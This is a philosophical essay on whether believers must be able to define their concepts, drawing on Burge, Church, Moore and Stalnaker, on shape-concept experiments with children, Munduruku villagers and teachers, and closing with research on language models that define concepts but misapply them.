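### Drinking orangutans

Some misunderstandings are so large that we don't take the speaker's words literally. Burge imagines a generally competent speaker who thinks "orangutan" is the word for a fruit drink and says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast for the last few weeks. We would say that he has the wrong word and believes he has been drinking some kind of juice, not that he believes he has been drinking apes.

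This speaker may be as ready to accept correction as the patient with arthritis, but he fails Peacocke's second condition because he does not know even roughly what kind of thing the word stands for. In Abath's terms, he does not know even in part what an orangutan is. Deference is therefore not enough for having a concept.

When corrected, the patient gives up the belief about his thigh but keeps his other beliefs about arthritis, such as that it is painful and that he has it in his ankles. The drinker keeps his belief about what he had for breakfast and gives up the word. The patient's beliefs were already connected to arthritis in many ways, and deference settles only whether he had in mind the concept ARTHRITIS or a similar one such as THARTHRITIS. Deference has no such choice to settle for the drinker, because none of his beliefs about breakfast are close to being true of apes.

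There is no sharp line between partly understanding a concept and lacking it. A person who takes "cardioid" for the name of a heart complaint does not share a teacher's belief that the curve on the board is a cardioid. A person who knows only that a cardioid is some kind of curve, and will accept whatever the teacher says about which curves are cardioids, satisfies Peacocke's three conditions. By that standard, this person believes that the curve is a cardioid, though most of us would hesitate to say so of someone who could not pick out another cardioid from a page of curves.

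## Experiments on people who use concepts they cannot define

The child who sorts plates and the pupil with the wrong definition are invented, but psychologists and education researchers have tested many people like them. Their results bear mainly on premise 3 of the definition argument, that whoever grasps a concept can state what it is. To refute this premise, researchers have to find people who have the concept of a circle but cannot define it. They can fairly easily find people who sort circles well and define them badly, but it is harder to show that the concept these people sort with is CIRCLE.

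### How young children pick out circles

Clements, Swaminathan and colleagues (1999), in *Young children's concepts of shape*, individually interviewed 97 children aged three to six, asking them to pick out shapes of a given kind and explain their choices. The children relied mainly on visual matching, but they could also recognise parts and simple properties of familiar shapes. They recognised circles easily but had trouble describing them, and those who did mostly said "round".

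The Dutch educators Pierre and Dina van Hiele proposed that children first judge shapes purely by how they look. Clements and colleagues conclude that even at this level children combine images with some knowledge they can put into words. They also think there is an earlier level. According to a National Academies Press report, children at that earlier level cannot yet reliably tell circles, triangles and squares from other shapes.

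Children's reasons are imperfect evidence of how they choose, because a child may pick a shape first and think of a reason afterwards. Circles are also an easy test because they differ only in size, so a child who remembers one circle will recognise the rest. Triangles can be long and thin or stand on a corner, so a child who matches them to a remembered picture will reject some.

Fisher et al. (2013) studied whether teaching can change this reliance on typical looks. They introduced shapes to 70 four- and five-year-olds from a Philadelphia suburb through guided play, direct instruction or free play. The children in guided play, where an adult helped them discover what makes something a triangle, learned the most. So young children can learn to use defining features, although they don't start with them.

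### Geometry in Munduruku villages

The Munduruku are an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon. Many live in scattered villages with little or no schooling and no rulers, compasses or maps. Their language has few geometrical words, though speakers use various metaphors instead. In *Core Knowledge of geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2006), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues showed them 45 sets of six pictures and asked them to point to the "weird" or "ugly" picture in each set. Five of the pictures had a geometrical property that the sixth lacked. *Geometry in the Amazon*, by Waldman, reports that 14 children and 30 adults took part.

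Guessing would give about 17 per cent correct answers, but the average was 67 per cent, and even the lowest scorer got 44 per cent. Munduruku adults and children did about as well as American children, while American adults did better. The same sets tended to be hard for everyone.

The Munduruku did very well with circles. They had more trouble with sets about points at equal distances, though they still did better than chance. Geometers define a circle by equal distances, so if people recognised circles by first noticing that the distances are equal, we would expect equal distances to be at least as easy to notice as circles. But the comparison isn't decisive, since the visual system might measure distances more easily on a continuous curve than between separate dots.

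One could object that the participants only noticed which picture looked different. Dehaene and colleagues reply that judgements of similarity reflect how the mind organises what it sees, but they also ran a second test. They hid an object in one of three containers arranged in a triangle. Participants, facing away from the containers, saw a small map with a star marking the hiding place, then turned round to search. They looked in the right container first 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. To do this, they had to match distances and angles on the map to an arrangement about ten times larger. This is better evidence of geometrical thought than spotting an odd picture, though it does not involve recognising circles.

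The objection to the picture test has since become stronger. The 2025 study *Crows recognize geometric regularity* found that crows can also pick the odd shape out of six, using geometric regularities that nonhuman primates had not been shown to recognise in earlier tests. Crows may have some geometrical concepts, but anyone who doubts this should not credit people with such concepts merely for passing this kind of test.

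Izard, Pica and colleagues (2011), in *Flexible intuitions of Euclidean geometry in an Amazonian indigene group*, asked 22 Munduruku adults and eight children about geometric properties that nobody can see. They described two worlds, one flat and endless and the other very round, in which villages stood for points and straight paths for lines. Participants answered 21 questions about each world, such as whether a path through a village could avoid ever crossing another path. In the flat world it can, but on a sphere any two straight paths eventually meet.

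The Munduruku adults correctly answered 93 per cent of the questions about the flat world and 72 per cent of those about the round world, and the children did about as well. Their main mistake was to say that some paths on the round world never meet. American adults and French children of the same ages showed the same pattern.

In another task, participants saw two corners of a triangle and estimated the angle at the missing third. With their estimates, the three angles correctly added up to nearly 180 degrees on average in the flat world and to more in the round world. American five- and six-year-olds did much worse. They based their estimates on the distance between the two visible corners and ignored the angles there.

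Researchers disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Science News' *Geometric minds skip school* reports that Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on both studies, thinks evolution has given people core knowledge of space, whereas the psychologist Nora Newcombe stresses early experience of moving about and handling objects. Premise 3 is doubtful on either account if the participants could not define the concepts they used, but neither study asked them to. People without geometry lessons probably would not have produced Euclid's definitions, but they might have explained a straight path in other words.

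In *Visual foundations of Euclidean geometry*, Izard, Pica and Spelke (2022) used the picture test again, with 112 people from the United States and 25 Munduruku. Participants of all ages in both groups found the figure with a different shape or size, even though the figures were turned at various angles. Only American adults noticed when a figure was a mirror image of the others. Mirror images count as the same figure in Euclidean geometry, so people seem to notice roughly the properties that matter in it, whether or not they have studied it.

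### Concept image and concept definition

In 1980 the mathematics educators Shlomo Vinner and Rina Hershkowitz distinguished a student's *concept image* from the student's *concept definition*. The concept image is everything the student associates with the concept, including mental pictures, properties and procedures. The concept definition is "a form of words used to specify that concept", in the much-quoted wording David Tall and Vinner gave a year later. It may be the formal definition that mathematicians accept or a personal one. The pupil who thinks that circles are the figures of constant width has a personal concept definition, but sorts the classroom shapes using a concept image that is more accurate than that definition.

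Tsamir, Tirosh and colleagues (2014), in *Early-years teachers' concept images and concept definitions*, found adults who use a concept they cannot define. They asked 28 Israeli teachers of four- to six-year-olds to write a mathematically acceptable definition of a circle. Five wrote nothing, and another five only discussed Hebrew's separate words for the circular line and the area inside it. None of the remaining 18 gave the standard definition. Eight mentioned equal distances, radii or "rays", and seven a centre or middle point. One wrote that a circle is a closed shape without vertices, which is also true of an ellipse.

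After handing in their definitions, 18 of the teachers decided which of five figures were circles. The figures were a circle, a triangle, a spiral, an ellipse and a ten-sided polygon. The teachers' answers were 98 per cent correct. One teacher accepted the ellipse and another the spiral, and neither had offered a definition.

The study is small, and its second part included only one circle. Some of the definitions were nearly right, such as one that required all parts of a circle to be equally far from the centre. But several teachers did not come close, and it would be absurd to say that they have no beliefs about circles, since they have university degrees and introduce the shape to children as part of their job. Their difficulty is not unusual. Tsamir and colleagues mention an earlier finding that many trainee primary teachers could draw a square but few could define one adequately.

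The same study also found teachers who defined a shape correctly but misidentified examples of it. Nearly all the teachers defined triangles correctly, but three of those who did accepted a "triangle" with rounded corners. One of the three, who had defined a triangle as a polygon with three sides, also accepted an open figure and a long, thin pentagon. The researchers suggest that she may have recited the definition without understanding "polygon", or may have been using "triangle" as people do for road signs with rounded corners. Another teacher wrote that the two ends of a cylinder are equal circles, then accepted a cylinder with one end cut at a slant. Her definition excludes that shape, because a slanted cut makes an ellipse.

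People can therefore sort correctly without stating a definition, and being able to state one doesn't guarantee that they will. The researchers recommend teaching people to consult the definition when it conflicts with their image of the concept. This advice makes sense only if people can have the concept without already consulting the definition in such cases.

### Do hearers unpack words into definitions?

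A defender of definitions may say that people use them unconsciously, even when they cannot state them. Many linguists once held, for example, that "kill" means "cause to die" and that anyone who understands "The farmer killed the goose" unconsciously replaces the verb with this definition. Jerry Fodor, Merrill Garrett, Edward Walker and Cornelia Parkes looked for signs of this in *Against Definitions* (1980).

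Their method was to ask people how closely two words in a sentence are related. Compare these two sentences:

- John persuaded Mary to leave.
- John expected Mary to leave.

In the first sentence, Mary is the person John persuaded. In the second, John expected an event, Mary's leaving, so "Mary" belongs more closely with "leave" than with "expected". People's ratings reflected this difference even though the sentences look alike, so the method seemed able to detect hidden structure.

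If hearers break "kill" down into "cause to die", then the sentence about the farmer has a hidden structure too. In that structure, the farmer causes an event, the goose's dying, so "goose" should seem less closely related to "killed" than it would to a verb with no such definition, such as "saw". The experimenters found no such difference and concluded that people understand "kill" without breaking it down.

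This is evidence against the unpacking theory, but only if the ratings are a good guide to structure. György Gergely and Thomas Bever argued in 1986 that they are not, because other things influence how closely related two words seem. Later experiments with a different method gave the unpacking theory some support. Gail McKoon and Talke Macfarland (2002) found that people take longer to process verbs like "break", which on some theories include the idea of causing a change, than verbs like "bloom", which do not. However, a verb could include the idea of causing something and still have no full definition.

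The dispute matters less for premise 3 than for weaker versions of it. Even if people did unpack "kill", they would do it unconsciously, and premise 3 requires a definition that they can state. But someone who claims only that believers have an unconscious definition needs evidence that there is one. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) describe a model in which a concept has no internal structure but is linked to several kinds of structure. On a view like this, a geometer's concept CIRCLE could be linked to a definition that isn't part of the concept, and a child could have the same concept linked only to how circles typically look.

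### Better and worse odd numbers

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others, and rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. Many psychologists took such ratings to show that a concept has no definition and rests on overlapping similarities among its members, as Wittgenstein had suggested for GAME.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, checked this reasoning by running Rosch's experiments on concepts that do have definitions. They tested odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure alongside sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. Subjects gave graded ratings for all of these, and rated 3 a better odd number than 447, although both are odd for the same reason. In a second experiment, people were quicker to confirm that the better examples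 belonged to the category.

When asked directly, new subjects in the third experiment said that being an odd number is not a matter of degree. They then gave graded ratings to examples anyway. So people can rate examples by degrees without believing that membership comes in degrees, and graded ratings do not show that a concept lacks a definition.

Armstrong and colleagues consider a theory in which a concept has two parts, a core that determines what belongs to it and a quick procedure for identifying examples. This theory would explain their results, and defenders of definitions could still hold that the core is a definition. But the researchers doubt that lists of features can describe concepts in general. They also chose concepts whose definitions are widely known, so their experiment cannot show that people have definitions for other concepts.

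In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), Gary Lupyan found that a sizeable minority of the educated adults he tested said that 400 is more even than 798. Some classified 798 as odd, presumably because two of its three digits are odd. Many didn't count figures with three unequal sides as triangles. People made such mistakes even without time pressure and when they could state exactly what makes a number even or a figure a triangle. These errors go beyond the graded ratings of 1983 and resemble those of the Israeli teachers. How typical something looks seems to influence whether people think it belongs to a category, and knowing the definition doesn't always prevent this.

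### A test to separate CIRCLE from ROUND-LOOKING

Suppose a child has no concept of a circle but has the concept ROUND-LOOKING, which applies to whatever looks round from where the child is standing. This child would sort plates, coins and jar lids perfectly. So would most participants in the experiments above, if they had only this concept. Fodor's objection to explaining concepts by sorting applies here, because people would make the same piles with either concept. To tell which concept someone has, an experimenter needs objects whose actual shape differs from how they look, and has to see what the person does on learning the actual shape.

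Tilted flat figures are such objects. From far enough away, a figure tilted by an angle *t* appears shortened in one direction to cos *t* times its true length, which is half at 60 degrees. A circular hoop at this tilt looks like an oval twice as wide as it is high. An oval hoop twice as long as it is wide looks circular when it is tilted so that its length appears halved.

The child looks at both hoops through a small hole, walks round them to see how they stand, and then returns to the hole. The experimenter asks two questions about each hoop: "Does it look like a circle from here?" and "Is it really a circle?" The expected answers are as follows.

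| | Looks like a circle? | Is a circle, for a child with CIRCLE | Is a circle, for a child with only ROUND-LOOKING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted circular hoop | no | yes | no |
| Tilted oval hoop | yes | no | yes |

A child could pass this test with a slightly better concept, LOOKS ROUND FROM STRAIGHT AHEAD. The second part of the test therefore uses a shape that looks round from straight ahead but isn't. Izard and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that educated adults can tell ellipses apart when their proportions differ by ten per cent or less, so the shape's length and width must differ by much less than that. A lid 201 millimetres long and 200 millimetres wide should work.

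The experimenter puts this lid and a circular lid in rims that fit them exactly. The circular lid turns freely, but the other jams, because a circle is the only closed curve that fits its own outline at every angle. The child's comments on the jammed lid can then indicate which concept the child has, without the child having to define it. For a child with LOOKS ROUND FROM STRAIGHT AHEAD, it is a round lid that surprisingly won't turn. A child with CIRCLE has a reason to doubt that the lid is quite round, and may ask to measure it.

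A third part could test which condition guides the child. NZ Maths' *Getting Round to It* describes a classroom activity in which students draw a circle with chalk and a skipping rope while one of them stands in the centre. If the chalk line bulges inwards, a child who tells the others to pull the rope tight is correcting the distance from the centre. This would be some evidence that the child implicitly knows the equal-distance condition, which sorting cannot show.

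The experimenter should count only the first answer to each problem, since seeing lids jam might teach the child something new about circles. A child may also know that the second lid is slightly too long and still call it a circle, as most adults would in everyday speech. The experimenter can avoid this problem by asking which of the two lids is more exactly a circle.

Passing the test would be good evidence that a child has CIRCLE, but failing it would be much weaker evidence that the child lacks it. John Flavell and colleagues showed in the 1980s that many three-year-olds have trouble with any question that contrasts how a thing looks with what it is. When shown a sponge that looks like a rock, they often say that it looks like a sponge. Such a child might fail the hoop test without having any particular difficulty with circles.

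Adults also sometimes reason badly about circles. In *Going Round in Circles*, Hamami and Amalric tested adults who had first passed a short test on circles and the words for their positions. Suppose that point A is inside both of two circles, and point B is on the second circle but outside the first. It doesn't follow that the circles cross, because the first may be a small circle wholly inside the second. On problems of this kind, where finding the counterexample may require imagining a circle changing size, 46 adults chose the right answer only 15 per cent of the time. They were right 38 per cent of the time on invalid inferences that they could refute just by sliding a circle to a new position, and 78 per cent of the time on valid inferences.

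Those adults had the concept CIRCLE, but they seem to have imagined the circles as rigid objects that they could move but not resize. Among Harvard students whose diagram let them find the counterexample just by sliding circles, 65 per cent of answers to the harder kind of problem were correct, compared with 29 per cent among students whose diagram required resizing. A child who draws the wrong conclusion from a jammed lid may likewise have the right concept but fail to imagine the one possibility that matters.

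## Beliefs about words and meanings

An experimenter has to use words to ask whether a jammed lid is really a circle, so a child who answers wrongly may only have misunderstood the word "circle". Philosophers have applied this kind of explanation to much more than children's mistakes. Perhaps the pupil who thought that constant width makes a figure a circle was wrong about English rather than about circles, and perhaps anyone who learns something from an analysis learns a fact about words. This also seems to offer a way around the definition argument, because a child who cannot define a circle could still believe that the word "circle" applies to the plate.

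### Use and mention

Someone who says that circles have no corners *uses* the word "circle" to talk about shapes. Someone who says that "circle" has six letters is talking about the word itself, and so *mentions* it. Writers usually put a mentioned word in quotation marks. Philosophers call a belief *metalinguistic* if it is about words, sentences or meanings.

A person or animal can respond to a word without having a metalinguistic belief. A toddler may look at the plate when she hears "circle", and a dog may run to the door when it hears "walk". Neither has to believe anything about the word, just as people don't need beliefs about blinking to blink at a bright light.

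A traveller in Budapest who sees "kör" on a sign may believe that it is a Hungarian word with three letters. This is a belief about an expression, and the traveller can have it without any idea what the expression means. After looking it up, the traveller also believes that "kör" means circle. The new belief is about circles as well as the word, so it contains the concept CIRCLE, which the earlier belief did not.

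### Moore's suggestion

Moore admitted that he could not solve the paradox of analysis, but he suspected that "to be a brother is to be a male sibling" is partly about the expressions in it. *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis* (1980) points out that he never developed this idea. A natural way to develop it is to say that the geometer's definition states the trivial fact that a concept is itself, but also conveys that the word "circle" and a certain long phrase both express that concept, which may be new information. "A circle is a circle" contains no second expression, so it conveys nothing new.

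The idea also helps with the second of Ackerman's paradoxes, in which replacing "male sibling" with "brother" turns a true statement about how one analyses BROTHER into a false one. If the true statement is partly about the phrase "male sibling", changing the phrase can make it false, just as the true statement that "brother" has seven letters becomes false when "brother" is replaced with "male sibling".

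But the suggestion fits badly with Moore's complaint, earlier in the same reply, that he could learn that two foreign expressions are synonymous without learning anything about a concept. If people learn from a correct analysis only that two expressions have the same meaning, they should learn equally little about the concept.

### Church's translation test

To help decide whether a statement is about words, Church translated it literally into another language and checked whether any of the original words had to stay. He credits the idea to Langford, the logician whose essay on Moore had prompted Moore's admission.

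Church's target in 1950 was Carnap, who wanted to analyse beliefs without assuming that there are propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analysis made "Columbus believed that the world is round" synonymous with a statement about how Columbus was disposed to respond to an English sentence. It did not matter that Columbus spoke no English, because he would have agreed to a synonymous sentence in a language he knew. Church translated the report and its analysis into German:

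- Kolumbus glaubte, dass die Welt rund ist.
- Kolumbus war bereit, den englischen Satz "The world is round" zu bejahen.

A German reader who knows no English learns from the first German sentence what shape Columbus thought the world was, but learns from the second only that Columbus was ready to agree to some English sentence. The German sentences therefore differ in meaning. If translation preserves meaning, the English originals differ too, and the analysis is wrong.

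Translation into German also distinguishes the child's belief about a shape from the child's belief about a word. "The child believes that the plate is a circle" becomes "Das Kind glaubt, dass der Teller ein Kreis ist", which contains no English word. "The child believes that 'circle' is an English word" becomes "Das Kind glaubt, dass 'circle' ein englisches Wort ist". The second translation has to keep the English word, because replacing it with "Kreis" would attribute to the child a false belief about a German word.

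The geometer's definition, like the belief about the plate, is not even partly about the English expressions used to state it. In German it begins "Ein Kreis ist die Menge aller Punkte", and a pupil in Berlin can learn from it what a pupil in London learns from the English version. Similarly, mathematicians writing in French and German worked out the modern definition of a limit, and it would be odd to say that English-speaking students now learn something different from it.

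A weaker form of Moore's suggestion can survive this. People often learn something from a remark other than what it is about, such as that the speaker has a cold. Perhaps each pupil similarly learns from the definition that two expressions in the pupil's own language mean the same. But a traveller who knows no Hungarian could learn from a reliable friend that "kör" and a long Hungarian phrase mean the same without learning anything about the distance from a circle's centre to its edge. The pupils learn more than the traveller because they understand the defining phrase. Children who draw a circle with a rope may notice the equal distances without hearing that phrase.

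*Lifting the Church Ban on Quotational Analysis* mentions several published objections to Church's argument. An obvious one is that translators do translate quoted words. The characters in an English edition of *Crime and Punishment* speak English inside the quotation marks, so perhaps the sentence that Columbus would have affirmed should be translated into German too. But a novel's translator is trying to tell the story, and when a character makes a pun or misspells a word, the translator has to keep the original wording or add an explanation.

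Church also had an argument that does not depend on translation. If English had developed with the words "round" and "square" exchanged, people who agreed to "the earth is round" would have believed that the earth is square. Inferring Columbus's belief from his disposition therefore requires a fact about English that the analysis does not supply.

Carnap replied that by "English" he meant a language with certain fixed rules of meaning, so the sentence could not have meant anything else in English. Church conceded that this weakened the objection and made two further points. First, a German philosopher giving the same kind of analysis would mention a German sentence, and would therefore give a different analysis of the same belief. Second, someone might accept Carnap's analysis of what Columbus believed without seeing that the belief follows from it. The second point is riskier for Church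 than the first because, as the encyclopedia notes, his own solution to the paradox of analysis seems to allow people to accept one side of a correct analysis and not the other.

The test does not always show that a belief is about things, as Church's "fortnight" reply to Mates illustrates. German has no single word for a fortnight, but it has both a word for a circle and a phrase that defines it, so the German definition of a circle does not reduce to "ein Kreis ist ein Kreis" ("a circle is a circle").

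### Stalnaker on necessary truths

In *Inquiry* (1984), the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker made a proposal related to Moore's. Stalnaker defends the possible-worlds theory of propositions, which seems to imply that everybody believes every theorem. He answers that people may not know that a particular *sentence* expresses the one necessarily true proposition.

The sentence "The closed curve that encloses the most area for its length is a circle" would have been false if "circle" had meant square. It is therefore a contingent fact that the sentence is true. Someone who doubts the theorem has not yet ruled out the possible worlds in which the sentence is false, and Steiner's argument rules them out.

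This makes a proof informative even though everybody already believes the proposition it proves. But Steiner's readers had usually understood the words "curve", "area", "length" and "circle" for years. The philosopher Hartry Field turned this observation into an objection, which is easiest to see in arithmetic.

Suppose a pupil knows what "17", "23" and "391" stand for and what the signs for multiplication and equality mean, but has not worked out whether 17 × 23 = 391. In every possible world where the symbols have those meanings, the equation is true. So a pupil who believes the symbols have those meanings has ruled out every world where the equation is false. On the possible-worlds theory, that amounts to believing that the equation is true. But the pupil doesn't believe this yet, and doesn't seem to lack information about what any symbol means.

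Stalnaker can reply that people's beliefs are divided into compartments. The pupil may believe the facts about "17" in one compartment and those about the multiplication sign in another, and calculating brings them together. This is a reasonable description of calculating, but most of the explanation now comes from the compartments. They would be needed even where nobody is wondering about a sentence. For example, a farmer may know that her orchard has 17 rows of 23 trees without knowing that it has 391 trees.

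### The patient and the word "arthritis"

The same account readily extends to Burge's patient, who fears that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. One could say that he believed only that the word "arthritis" applied to the ailment in his thigh. In *Mental arthritis*, Iacona (1999) considers reformulating the case along these lines. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Donald Davidson describes a person who misuses a word as wrong about what a good dictionary would say, and finds such mistakes philosophically uninteresting.

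MIT OpenCourseWare's *Burge, 'Individualism and the mental'* has students assess Burge's criticisms of four ways of redescribing the case. Burge can allow that the patient was wrong about the word, but he denies that this was the patient's only mistake. The patient was worried about his thigh, and a belief about a word would not by itself explain the worry. The patient also had to believe that a disease he dreaded was causing the pain.

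Burge's argument against Church, from the year before, suggests another reason. Most people who know the word "arthritis" accept that it applies to an ailment if and only if the ailment is arthritis. A patient who accepts this truism, and who believes that the word applies to the ailment in his thigh, can very easily infer that the ailment is arthritis. The redescription is supposed to avoid attributing that second belief to him. Anyone who offers it must therefore deny that he accepts the truism, or that he ever combines it with his belief about the word.

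Church's test, used as he used it for "fortnight", gives the redescription some support, but the result depends on which German word the translator chooses for arthritis. A translator who used "Gelenkentzündung", literally "joint inflammation", would report that the patient fears he has a joint inflammation in his thigh, which sounds like a contradiction. One might then conclude, as Church did about Mates, that the fear must really be about the English word. A translator who used "Arthritis", which is also a German word, could report the fear naturally. Preferring one word to the other already involves a view about what the patient believes, which is close to Burge's complaint that one has to settle whether a report is true before deciding how to translate it.

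Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, stresses the drawbacks of redescription. We would have to redescribe a very large number of ordinary reports, because most people are wrong about something their words apply to. We would also lose psychological generalisations. For example, we say of doctors and patients alike that people who believe they have arthritis tend to avoid lifting heavy pans. If the patient's beliefs are about a word and the doctor's are about a disease, one explanation no longer covers both.

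Burge's speaker with the odd theory of sofas cannot be mistaken about usage, since he knows how everybody else uses the word. Sawyer also describes the second half of that example, in which the objects that look like sofas in a community are works of art that would collapse if anyone sat on them. Everybody there knows this except one man, who assumes that the others take the objects for furniture. When he begins to suspect that they are not furniture, he is right about the objects but wrong about what other people think and say. Mistakes about things and mistakes about words can therefore occur separately, and a theory that treats mistakes about things as mistakes about words cannot describe these two men.

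In other cases the two questions are connected. Sawyer, following Burge, argues that finding out what sofas are and what "sofa" means are parts of a single project. Competent speakers reflect on clear examples and agree on a description, such as "upholstered furniture for two or more people to sit on". Their agreement fixes what the word means in the language, but the examples may still show that the description is wrong. This preserves part of Moore's suggestion, since an analysis can teach people about the word "circle" *by* teaching them about circles.

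### Defining "word"

Even if these objections failed, and the child's belief about the plate were really a belief about the word "circle", the definition argument would apply to the new belief:

1. Believing that "circle" is a word requires grasping the concept WORD.
2. A correct analysis of WORD states what a word is.
3. Whoever grasps WORD can state what a word is.

Conclusion: whoever believes that "circle" is a word can define "word".

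Suppose a playmate points to a square and calls it a circle. A child might answer "No, it's a square," which is about the shape, or "That's the wrong word," which is about the word. A child who gives the second answer seems to believe that the playmate used the wrong word, though few such children could define "word."

Ioanna Papandropoulou and Hermine Sinclair reported in 1974 that young children asked for an example of a long word often named a long thing, such as a train. Such answers suggest that the children had not yet separated words from what they stand for. In 1996, however, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues used an easier task, in which a storyteller paused and asked the child to repeat the last word. Many children of about five could do this, even when the last word was a small one like "the". These children can pick out words in practice but do badly when they have to say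 what a word is.

Linguists have not agreed on a definition either. Spaces on a page cannot define words in general, because Chinese writing does not put spaces between words and many languages have no writing. Spacing also varies between languages, so English has a space in "coffee cup" but German has none in "Kaffeetasse". In 1933 Leonard Bloomfield defined a word as a smallest form that can stand alone as an utterance, yet people hardly ever say just "the". "Don't" sounds like one word but behaves grammatically like two. In 2011 Martin Haspelmath reviewed the usual criteria and concluded that none of them, alone or together, picks out words in all languages. If premise 3 were true of WORD, Haspelmath could not have believed that "circle" is a word.

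"Means" and "true" are no easier to define. Dark clouds mean rain, but not in the way that the German word "Regen" means rain, and philosophers still dispute what the second kind of meaning is. As for truth, the Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. English is not a formal language, but anyone who tries to define "true" in English for all English sentences has to deal with "This sentence is not true". A child can believe that what a playmate said is true without being able to define "true".

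A defender might repeat the original move and say that the child only believes that the word "word" applies to "circle". But this belief contains the concept APPLIES TO, so the defender must either give the child's definition of that concept or repeat the move with the expression "applies to". However many times the defender repeats the move, the resulting belief still contains concepts.

Treating the child's belief as a belief about words may not even remove the need to grasp CIRCLE. If the child believes that "circle" means circle, then by premise 1 the child has to grasp CIRCLE as well as MEANS. A belief that "circle" has six letters avoids this, but the child learns nothing about plates from it. So describing beliefs as being about words does not reduce what premise 3 requires. The same is true if the supposed believer is a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, which some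 people say knows only about words.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge has long opposed "hyper-intellectualization", which includes the idea that people can represent the world objectively only if they also represent the conditions that make this possible. An example would be claiming that a small child needs a theory of words before having beliefs about plates, even though children ask for the round biscuit well before they talk about words.

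### "'Circle' means circle"

The child does not meet the demand for "circle" by saying that "circle" means circle, even though this states a contingent fact about English. Anyone can produce such a statement by putting an expression in quotation marks, adding "means", and repeating the expression without the marks. A pupil who has never seen a cardioid can correctly say that "cardioid" means cardioid.

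The procedure would also work if the language were different. In the imaginary English with "round" and "square" exchanged, speakers could truly say, "'The earth is square' means that the earth is square", but they would be stating a different fact from the one we state with those words. So the pupil knows that the sentence about "cardioid" is true without knowing the fact that makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* uses the same distinction to answer Burge's objection about "attorney".

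Translation shows that "'Circle' means circle" is informative. A German who knows no English would learn something worth knowing from "'Circle' bedeutet Kreis", and could easily get it wrong by guessing. The English sentence seems empty only because its readers need to know what "circle" means to understand it.

A child who knows what "circle" means can bring the round lid when someone asks for the circle, object when a playmate calls a square a circle, and understand a new request, such as to draw a circle round the cat. The child can do all this without a definition, and repeating "'circle' means circle" would not add to these abilities.

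A fuller definition does not always bring understanding either. A cardioid is the path of a point on the rim of a circle as the circle rolls around another of the same size. A pupil who understands this can trace most of the curve by rolling a coin around a second, stationary coin of the same size and marking where one spot on the moving rim goes. Another pupil may memorize the definition and repeat it whenever asked what "cardioid" means, but have no idea what to do with the coins.

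## Language models that define a concept and misapply it

Language models can define a concept but fail to apply it, like the pupil who can recite the definition of a cardioid but does not know what to do with the coins. The child who sorts plates but cannot define a circle has the opposite problem. The models' training helps to explain their failure.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this training in two stages. In the first, a network of adjustable numerical weights processes text, often trillions of words of it. At each point the network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable. In the second stage, engineers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its responses. The first-stage text includes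 textbooks and encyclopedias, where much the same words repeatedly follow "a circle is the set of". A model that predicts such text well can therefore produce the definition, regardless of what else it can do with circles.

A language model may be able to do more than recite definitions. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to conclude that a model has no ability more sophisticated than predicting text just because it learned by predicting text. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can apply the definitions they produce.

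A model that defines a concept without grasping it would be a counterexample to the claim that whoever can define a concept grasps it. Teachers often rely on this claim when they ask for definitions in an exam. Premise 3 of the definition argument is the converse, that whoever grasps a concept can define it, so such a model would not refute it.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades meant to look like real settlements. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 concepts from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They judged 94.2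 per cent of the definitions correct.

The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task:

- **Classification:** deciding whether an example is an instance of the concept. Some of the literary examples came from recent poetry competitions, and doctoral students in economics wrote the ones for game theory. For the biases, psychologists labelled posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
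- **Generation:** producing an instance that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

Where a model had defined the concept correctly, it still got about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong, and 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks. (The published rate for classification is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate there so that 1 would stand for pure guessing.)

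In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it supplied "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

Mancoridis and colleagues use such cases to argue that exams written for people may not be valid tests of models. Nobody can check a pupil's verdict on every possible haiku, so teachers ask a few questions and infer how the pupil would judge the rest. The inference works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

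The argument can be put more exactly. Let an *interpretation* of a concept be a function *f* that marks each relevant string of text, such as a proposed definition or example, as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct one. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set such that

> for every *f* in *H*, if *f* agrees with *f*\* on all of *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

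A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. But if a model can have an interpretation outside *H*, it may answer them all correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They treat the definition of a concept as its keystone.

### People also define and misapply

The formal argument is sound, but a definition is probably not a keystone even for people. Some of the Israeli teachers and some of the adults in Lupyan's experiments could state a correct definition but still misclassified examples. Their interpretations belong to *H* and agree with the correct one on the definition, but differ from it on some examples.

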